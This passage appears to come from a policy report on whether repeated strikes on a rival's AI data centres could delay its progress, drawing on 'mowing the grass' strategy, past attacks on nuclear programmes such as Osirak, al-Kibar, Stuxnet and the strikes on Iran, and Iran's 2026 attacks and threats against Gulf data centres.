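The success at Leuna took 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. Modern missiles are far more accurate, so an attacker today would need far fewer weapons, but it would still have to get past the rival's defences repeatedly. The Allies were also already fighting a total war, so they didn't have to worry that the next raid would start one, which is the main risk of a campaign against a rival in peacetime.

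### The debate on "mowing the grass"

Israel has long used repeated force against opponents that rebuild. In *Mowing the Grass*, Inbar and Shamir (2013) describe its strategy against hostile non-state groups such as Hamas. They assume that the conflict can't be settled for the foreseeable future, and say Israel therefore uses force to wear down its enemies' capabilities rather than to pursue political goals that are out of reach. It shows considerable restraint between major operations. An operation that wears down those capabilities can count as a success even if everyone expects another one later.

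Cumulative deterrence is a more ambitious idea. The Israeli general Doron Almog applied it to terrorism in a 2004 article in Parameters, the US Army War College's journal. On this view, repeated defeats gradually persuade an enemy that force won't work, so that it eventually moderates its aims. Applied to AI, the third or fourth strike would destroy chips and also help convince the rival that rebuilding was a waste of money.

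But if a group knows that its enemy will destroy whatever it builds, it is unclear why it would ever rebuild. Gibilisco (2023), in *Mowing the grass*, studies this question with a model in which a group repeatedly decides whether to build capacity, and a government sees what it has built before deciding whether to attack. The same conditions can lead to three different outcomes, depending on what each side expects of the other:

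- The government always attacks a strong group, so the group never builds.
- The group always builds, and the government never attacks because the group would only rebuild.
- Both act unpredictably, and the group sometimes builds while the government sometimes attacks, which produces the familiar cycle.

Cumulative deterrence depends on repeated strikes moving the two sides from the cycle to the first outcome. Gibilisco's model shows that this outcome is possible, but not that strikes will bring it about.

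In the cycle, making it more expensive to build can leave the group strong more of the time. The government attacks just often enough to keep the group undecided about building. When building is more expensive, this takes fewer attacks, so the government attacks less. Export controls might have a similar effect on AI compute if they led the attacker to strike less often. However, the model assumes that the government can see any new capacity, which may not be true for a rival that hides its chips.

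Skill at limited strikes can also make a state's threat of a larger war less credible. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls such strikes "hassling" and argues that they can slow a rising state with smaller losses than a preventive war. But a state that expects only hassling may take more risks. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned away inspectors. Schram suggests that this may have led Saddam Hussein to expect another limited attack if he defied inspectors again, and so to take the risks that ended in the invasion of 2003. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since it depends on what Saddam expected. An AI power might similarly accept the loss of a data centre every year and misjudge how much its rival would tolerate.

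Critics of mowing the grass think it lets governments avoid the political dispute behind the violence. Hammes (2023), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, revisits his 2014 warning that the practice could lose Israel international support and get its soldiers killed. The Cato Institute's *Trump’s Ill-fated Attempt to Copy Israel’s ‘Mowing the Grass’ Strategy* argues that the United States has adopted a global version in which periodic attacks replace a political strategy. Inbar and Shamir could reply that they never promised a settlement, but Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 showed that an enemy can become more dangerous even while its opponent believes the strikes are keeping it weak.

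The strategy is also much riskier against a state. In *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran* (CSIS, 2026), Mona Yacoubian notes that Inbar and Shamir themselves said Iran required separate treatment and warned that the approach might become outdated if non-state groups acquired more powerful weapons or came to resemble states. Yacoubian argues that even a badly weakened Iran could answer each round of strikes by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, Gulf airports or energy facilities. Repeated attacks would also give Iran more reason to seek a nuclear weapon. A great power that already has nuclear weapons might instead threaten to use them unless the strikes on its data centres stopped.

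## What do attacks on nuclear programmes show?

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and these attacks are the longest record of strikes meant to delay a rival. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, while enriched uranium usually comes from centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope a bomb needs. Both routes depend on large, expensive plants, which attackers have targeted for much the same reason that a rival would target an AI programme's data centres.

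### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel feared the reactor would supply plutonium for a bomb. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has claimed Iraq never fully resumed its nuclear programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this.

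*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) makes the most detailed case against the raid, using Iraqi sources that were unavailable before the American invasion of 2003. It concludes that Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme until the attack triggered one. Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, and political momentum towards a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on this research in The National Interest. Osirak was also a poor source of plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted the reactor so its engineers could gain skills to use if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not monitor.

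After the raid, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret and with far more determination, this time using enriched uranium. By 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the work, it was close to being able to build one. The size of the programme surprised the UN inspectors who arrived after the war. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a successful raid can give the outside world a false sense of security while the target continues its work in secret.

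Even so, the attack may have delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), France had been a critical supplier but refused to help the programme after the raid. If Osirak was a training ground, Iraq also lost that training. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when a war that Israel could not have foreseen in 1981 stopped the work.

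Sceptics reply that Iraq would have struggled to make a bomb with Osirak anyway, because France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had discovered illegal plutonium production. If so, the raid led Iraq to replace an unworkable method with a better one.

Both sides could be right about the facts they stress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iraq, if left alone, had a 40% chance of committing itself to building a bomb, and a 60% chance of finishing it within ten years if it did. Its overall chance would be 24%. If the attack raised the first figure to 90% but halved the second to 30%, the overall chance would rise to 27%. Greater determination can therefore cancel out a large technical setback.

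There is strong evidence that Iraq tried harder to build a bomb after Israel's attack. It is less clear that the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because we don't know how long Iraq's programme would otherwise have lacked direction. Saddam Hussein was fighting a long war against Iran, a larger neighbour, and that might have persuaded him to seek a bomb even if Israel had not attacked.

### Al-Kibar

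In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said it was a reactor that North Korea had helped to build, and UN inspectors later found traces of uranium at the site. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. It did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate.

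No one can reliably estimate the setback, because no one knows when Syria would have finished a weapon. If Syria never restarted the programme, the attack ended it rather than delaying it. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how far the target's nuclear programme has advanced, which might explain why Syria gave up and Iraq tried harder. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding a supplier. A state partway to producing its own nuclear fuel might give up or try harder. A state that has mastered the process can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have more invested in the programme, so an attack may lead it to build a bomb sooner. Braut-Hegghammer offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and two raids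 by the same country can't establish it.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the damage at nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, an early and inefficient model. Iran's government admitted that the attackers had caused problems for "a limited number" of its machines.

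This was a modest loss. If Iran had taken a year to replace one centrifuge in nine while the others ran normally, it would have lost about six weeks of production.

Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), doubts that the Stuxnet worm caused even a temporary setback and calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Barzashka grants that enrichment might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but sees no actual setback in the data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Datamation, a technology news site, cites a report that production rose in the year after the worm was discovered.

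Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to an article from the Cato Institute. Those two figures can't show whether production dipped in between, or how large the stockpile would have been without the Stuxnet worm. The article also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet produced "at best" a temporary slow-down. That seems fair, since losing 1,000 centrifuges must have hindered Iran's programme somewhat, but nobody has shown that the effect was large.

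Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet benefited Iran if its government wanted the option of building a bomb. The worm exposed weaknesses that Iranian engineers could fix, and it made them more careful about security. Other countries believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, so Iran could continue with less attention from them. The last point is harder to test, because it depends on what those countries would have done if they had known the truth.

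Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles, but some analysts regard cyberattacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013 as a reply. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with those attacks.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

By 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that counts as weapons grade. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In 12 days, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*.

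Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the war. Its response to the American attack was much more limited, mainly missiles fired at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar (Carlin, 2026, *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War*).

Officials soon gave very different accounts of the damage:

- In late June, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated a setback of only a few months. Its preliminary report concluded that Iran's uranium stocks and some centrifuges had survived, while Israel believed the setback was several years, according to The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (2025).
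- The White House rejected the DIA's assessment. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, spoke of "total obliteration" in a statement that Fortune (2025) reported on 25 June.
- On 25 June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the strikes had severely damaged the programme, as reported in Nextgov's *Fresh evidence shows Iran’s nuclear program was ‘severely damaged,’ CIA director says* (2025).
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports as proof of a setback of years. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, noted that General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, left the assessment to the intelligence agencies.
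- On 2 July, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, estimated one to two years and then said "probably closer to two years", according to Military Times (2025).
- In November, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that a country with Iran's knowledge could rebuild. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* carried the remarks.

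Some of this disagreement was political, since President Trump had already declared complete success. But the officials were also answering different questions. Parnell was expressing the damage at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in years, as the fuller quotation in FDD's *‘We’re Probably Thinking Closer to 2 Years’* (2025) shows. Iran could build a bomb sooner than that if it had enough uranium and centrifuges elsewhere. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* argues that the length of the setback depends on the damage to buildings, whether Iran can still reach its uranium, and whether its underground facilities survived.

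*Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, examines each step towards a weapon. American and Israeli strikes destroyed Iran's only plant for turning processed uranium ore into gas, and probably many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow. But nearly 4,000 more centrifuges that were not running may be salvageable. Much of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% probably remains in tunnels at Isfahan. Much of the destroyed equipment served steps that Iran had already completed for this material, and Iran would need only a few centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade.

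American intelligence agencies later estimated a smaller setback than the Pentagon had. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews in May 2026, cites sources who said the agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb before the June 2025 strikes, and about nine months to a year afterwards. By those estimates, the strikes added roughly three to nine months.

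This estimate starts from the day Iran decides to build a weapon, which it may never do. Iran denies wanting one, and American intelligence agencies believe it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. As of October 2026, nearly 16 months after the attack, not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium, so the interruption had already lasted longer than the few months the DIA estimated. But this doesn't show that Iran needs that long to recover, since it may be holding back by choice or working in secret.

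### A wider war and a missing stockpile

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American officials repeatedly named the nuclear programme as a reason for the war, but American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional military and arms industry. Israel struck several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. By May, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how soon Iran could build a bomb. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American assessments of the programme, thinks the remaining uranium is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

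The agencies may be underestimating the setback. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that Iran now has fewer air defences to protect its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a bomb. ECFR estimates that Israel has killed 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, says "know-how certainly can be destroyed", even if knowledge can't. A physicist can learn the principles of a bomb from books, but may struggle to make one work without experienced colleagues.

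Iran retaliated far more broadly than in June 2025. It sharply reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and attacked targets across the Gulf, including data centres. By late November, at least 23 American service members had died, according to Carlin. Iran had more reason to fight this time because its enemies were attacking its leaders and army rather than a few nuclear sites. The two wars therefore fit the idea that a limited strike provokes less retaliation than a broad one, but they also show that a limited strike can be the first of several.

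The attacks also ended inspections of the bombed sites. Iran had restricted the IAEA's access since 2021 in response to the American withdrawal from a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear work, according to ECFR's *The nuclear programme before June 2025*. But inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They could estimate the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. In November 2026, the IAEA could not say where that uranium was or what condition it was in, and it could not account for another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

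In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other nuclear facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. Iran has some grounds for suspicion because both wars followed IAEA findings.

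Iran also has a stronger reason to build underground. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says it built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that satellite images in late 2025 showed more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

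Military pressure had not produced a settlement by the end of 2026. American intelligence analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In October, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, 16 months after the White House said that capacity was obliterated. Iran has been quickly building a fortified complex inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz since December 2025, according to a November report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The complex's purpose is unclear and may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The same report says Iran, Russia and China want an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against new attacks before inspections resume.

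On 4 December, Iran insisted that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until its enemies met all seven of its conditions. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

### Do such attacks usually cause delay?

In a 2011 study in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each one delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. They separated peacetime raids from attacks made while the two states were at war, because a wartime attacker may have other aims and face a more alert enemy.

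Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, either because the operation failed or because the attacker did not know where the important targets were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks but had only limited success against its nuclear plants, because they did not know about all of them.

The finding about peacetime attacks rests on the only two peacetime strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps count since 1941, the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. Historians still argue about Osirak, and Syria fell into civil war soon after the al-Kibar raid. The 16 attacks are also not all independent tests, because several struck the same programme.

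Fuhrmann and Kreps identify conditions that helped past attackers. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and both depended on foreign suppliers, whom an attack could scare off. Writing in 2012, they noted that Iran had scattered its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. Events since June 2025 have largely confirmed their warning about hidden facilities and material. But as far as outsiders can tell, Iran has been slower to resume enrichment than they expected.

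The 2011 study also found that attacks delayed a programme most when they came long before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage there is no imminent threat, so an attack is hardest to justify under international law and most likely to bring international condemnation. Waiting for better evidence strengthens the attacker's legal case but probably makes the strike less effective.

### Why past attacks may look safer than future ones

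Fuhrmann and Kreps have also studied when states attack nuclear facilities. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's facilities or seriously considered it. A major strength of the study is that it includes plans governments rejected, because completed attacks alone can't show why other governments held back.

States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country they had already fought, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, contrary to their prediction but consistent with the pattern, since the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes the year before.

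*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), a working paper from the same project, challenges the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. It found that states will risk substantial retaliation or condemnation if they see a particular country's bomb as a serious enough threat. This suggests that the threat of ordinary retaliation may not protect data centres.

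However, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the fear of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. Some cases also suggest that governments do consider how the target could retaliate. Israel bombed Osirak while Iraq was busy fighting Iran. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in reply, and the Americans negotiated instead.

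If attackers tend to choose targets that seem unlikely to retaliate, the historical record will make attacks look safer than they are. Suppose half of all possible targets would respond with a major war. If governments judge each target correctly 80% of the time and attack only those they think would not respond this way, major war will follow only 20% of attacks. A government that took 20% as the risk of attacking any rival would badly underestimate the danger, because the risk across all possible targets is 50%.

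Attackers may also prefer programmes that look easy to destroy. Osirak and al-Kibar were single buildings that aircraft could wreck in minutes. A planner can learn little from those strikes about a programme with dozens of sites, and past attackers may have left such programmes alone because they had so many sites.

### What carries over to AI compute?

Attackers have found it easier to destroy nuclear plants than the material those plants have already produced, such as Iran's uranium stockpile. A trained AI model is even harder to eliminate because the rival can keep backup copies. An attacker who wants to prevent a dangerous model therefore has to strike before the rival finishes training it.

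Iraq's nuclear programme lost years partly because France would not help it rebuild, and a country that imports its AI chips could face a similar problem after an attack. The comparison is weaker if export controls have already cut off most of those chips, because few suppliers would be left for an attack to scare off.

MAIM relies on both openness and the threat of sabotage, but the loss of inspections in Iran suggests that an attack could reduce openness. After an attack, the victim would probably see inspectors as people who had helped the enemy choose its targets. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and a strike would make it harder to create one.

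AI programmes differ from nuclear programmes because civilians also rely on their data centres. Few people outside a nuclear programme notice when a centrifuge hall stops working, but the loss of a large data centre could interrupt banking, hospital records and thousands of businesses. Iraq's leaders had to make a political decision to start a weapons programme, and Iran's have apparently not decided to resume enrichment. An AI company that lost a data centre, however, would start replacing it to keep serving its customers, even if its government did not want an arms race. An open-ended interruption like Syria's is therefore unlikely.

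AI compute is also easier to replace. Iran makes its own centrifuges under sanctions, whereas most AI developers can order standard chips from a manufacturer and install them in any suitable building. Capacity can also grow substantially between strikes. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a country's AI compute would increase by 84% in eight months, the time between the two campaigns against Iran.

None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons, and neither did China when the United States considered attacking its programme in the early 1960s. The United States and China now both have nuclear weapons and leading AI industries, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that the attackers did not face at Osirak, al-Kibar or Natanz.

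## What did Iran's strikes and threats against Gulf data centres achieve?

The data centres that Iran attacked in March 2026 belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Reuters called the attack in the UAE the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Iran later threatened to destroy many more such sites if the United States resumed the war.

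### What Amazon lost

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, AWS said "objects" had struck a zone in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. The technology news site 404 Media reported outages in a second UAE zone the same day.

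AWS did not name the cause until the afternoon of 2 March Pacific time, early on 3 March in the UAE, in a notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The Asia Society says all three were damaged on the same afternoon, while The Intercept, an American investigative outlet, dates the strikes to three days after the war began. Amazon's first notice shows that the first site was hit earlier than that, but it doesn't establish when drones hit the other two.

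The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting did further harm. Some banks had trouble operating. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and it became unavailable in April after AWS lost a second zone there. AWS gave its assessment in mid-September, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*:

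| Location | Damage | AWS's position in September |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | One zone damaged in March, a second disrupted in April | Cannot restore access; next update in early 2027 |
| UAE, first zone hit | Struck on 1 March, followed by fire | Cannot restore data held only there |
| UAE, other two zones | Both affected | Recovery continuing; update "in the coming months" |

AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Keeping copies of data in two availability zones protects a customer from an ordinary fire in one of them, but not from an attacker that disables both. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. However, AWS had urged its Bahrain customers to move to other regions after the first attack, and most did so before April. Amazon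 therefore lost the use of buildings and equipment for a long time, but most of its customers regained service much sooner.

In July, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed another attack, saying it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. The IRGC called the attack a response to American airstrikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. If the missiles hit, they struck a cloud region that had already been offline for about three months. Reports of Amazon's September statement mention only the damage in March and April.

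### Was Iran aiming at the American military?

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to highlight the data centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept found it unclear whether the sites served military customers, civilian ones or both. It also found no clear evidence that the attack had hindered any country's armed forces.

CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* says the AWS infrastructure that hosted Gulf banks and public services was also processing targeting data for American operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly argues that Washington made the region's data centres serve its military as well as civilians.

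Iran's stated motive is plausible but unproven, because no one has yet connected military work to the damaged sites. The Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud, but it may not have used these buildings. The Intercept notes that Amazon reserves separate cloud regions for the Pentagon, in undisclosed locations.

Iran's other targets suggest it also wanted to put economic pressure on the states that host American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the data centres as symbols of the UAE's and Bahrain's technological ambitions and reports a later drone attack on Dubai's financial centre. After a missile hit a building owned by Iran's Bank Sepah, Iran promised to strike American and Israeli "economic centers and banks" in the region.

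On 11 March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centres. Later that month, channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", according to The Express Tribune (2026). The list included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, but also Tesla and Boeing. The channels accused the companies of helping Israeli and American "terror operations" with their technology. A list this broad looks more like a warning to American business than a plan to disable particular military systems.

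### Why this was not an attack on a rival's AI programme

Iran attacked to weaken a wartime enemy and punish that enemy's partners, rather than to delay a rival's AI programme. It was not trying to stay ahead of the United States in AI, and it did not say that it wanted to slow American AI research. The Amazon sites provided cloud services to customers across the Middle East. There is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model there, so the strikes probably did not set one back.

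A strike on Stargate UAE, which Iran threatened but is not known to have hit, would be a closer match to the attacks on AI computing capacity that this report considers. The site is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42 with American partners that include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. But it would initially matter little to American AI. Its first 200 megawatts amount to less than 1% of the world's AI compute, if they hold about as much computing power per megawatt as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Losing them would delay American AI by about a week, assuming that the United States controls half of the world total and that its capacity grows in proportion to what survives.

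The attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether a great power would give up an AI programme under threat, but better evidence about how vulnerable data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about hypersonic missiles, but in the Gulf ordinary drones got past the defences of countries that expected an attack, and Amazon was still repairing the damage six months later.

### From strikes to threats

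Iran threatened Stargate UAE on 3 April, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Its armed forces published a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

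In October, Iranian officials made two different threats. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told the state broadcaster Press TV that many data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables would be destroyed if the war resumed. He valued this infrastructure at more than $2 trillion and said Iran had not yet put it on its target list, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. His claim about the target list seems inconsistent with the lists published in March and the video in April. It makes sense as a bargaining position, though, because the threat gives Iran leverage only while the infrastructure is intact.

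The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, made a broader demand. According to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, he warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI or data companies that help Iran's enemies. He said those that did would "face our enforcement".

Rezaei's threat is deterrence by punishment, since it is meant to keep the United States from resuming its attacks. Ghalibaf's is compellence, because it is meant to make Gulf states abandon projects they are already building, which they have shown little sign of doing.

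Rezaei repeated his warning in an interview that CNN published on 29 November. He predicted an American economic crisis worse than the one that began in 1929 and said "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for this and that America's AI industry doesn't depend only on Middle Eastern infrastructure. EnterpriseAM puts the major AI projects under construction in the region at more than $100 billion. Rezaei's figure is about 20 times higher, though his may also cover cables and existing data centres.

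Experts consulted by CNN expected the Gulf states to suffer most, losing income and their reputation as a safe place to invest, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*. Cutting the cables through the Strait of Hormuz would do limited damage elsewhere, since they carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth.

Iran's threat against Gulf data centres is weakened because Gulf governments would suffer most from an attack, but Washington decides whether to resume the war. To influence Washington, Iran has to frighten American investors or persuade Gulf rulers to plead for restraint. CSIS reports that some advisers in the Gulf now ask whether siding with the United States made them safer or made them a target, but these doubts do not amount to a change in American policy.

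### Did the threat keep the United States from attacking?

The United States does not appear to have resumed its strikes by early December, and there were no reports of a new Iranian attack on a Gulf data centre. International Business Times UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) then still described renewed American military action as only a possibility. The American naval blockade continued.

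Iran's restraint doesn't show whether Rezaei was bluffing, because the United States had not done what he warned against. The March strikes are better evidence that Iran would be willing to attack, but they don't show how many sites it could destroy if the Gulf states had more air defences around them.

American restraint is also hard to attribute to the threat. According to the Russian news outlet 360, Trump said on 8 October that he would suspend strikes until the congressional elections on 3 November. Rezaei's interview with Press TV came out after that announcement, so it cannot have caused the pause. It might have helped prolong the pause after the elections, but so might high oil prices, the hope of a deal or a belief that the blockade was working.

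A quiet period of a few weeks would be weak evidence of deterrence even without these complications. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat has any effect, and that the chance of the United States resuming its attacks within two months is 10% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Two months without an attack should then raise the observer's estimate that the threat has an effect from 50% to only 53%.

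The events of July are more informative. Iran had already hit Amazon's data centres, published lists of further targets and singled out Stargate UAE. The United States nevertheless attacked again on 8 July, saying it was responding to an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump suspended the ceasefire. The danger to data centres wasn't enough to prevent those strikes. Rezaei's later warning could still succeed where the earlier threats failed, because it was clearer about what would trigger an attack and more money had gone into the Gulf's data centres by then.

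Even if the threat deters bombing, the United States can still apply pressure in other ways. Rezaei made the threat conditional on renewed attacks, so Washington could keep up the blockade without meeting that condition. In November he said Iran was ready to break the blockade, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran threatens to strike US data centers if war resumes*, but he did not offer to spare the data centres if the United States lifted it.

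If the United States resumes the war and Iran then destroys several data centres, Iran will have proved that it meant its threat, but the threat will have failed to deter.

### Construction continues

Gulf states and their American partners have mostly kept building. EnterpriseAM reports no broad stoppages at the region's major AI projects. G42's data-centre division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in the last quarter of 2026, and Microsoft planned to open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia in November. Analysts blame the delays that have occurred on shortages caused by the worldwide building boom and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran may therefore have slowed construction more by blocking shipping than by hitting data centres.

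Continued work on projects that began before the war is weak evidence that investors are unafraid, because abandoning a half-finished building is expensive. New investment decisions are better evidence, and they are mixed. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of this was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment.

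OpenAI was supposed to become the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually take a fifth of its capacity. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress on the infrastructure. The delay might reflect fear of another attack, but large leases can also stall over price or timing.

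A more direct effect is on the cost of insurance, which EnterpriseAM reports has risen sharply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that the Middle East will remain a risky location long after the war. A company that can put its computing anywhere may decide that cheap power no longer makes up for the higher premiums. *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of a Responsible Statecraft article, names Singapore and India as possible alternatives.

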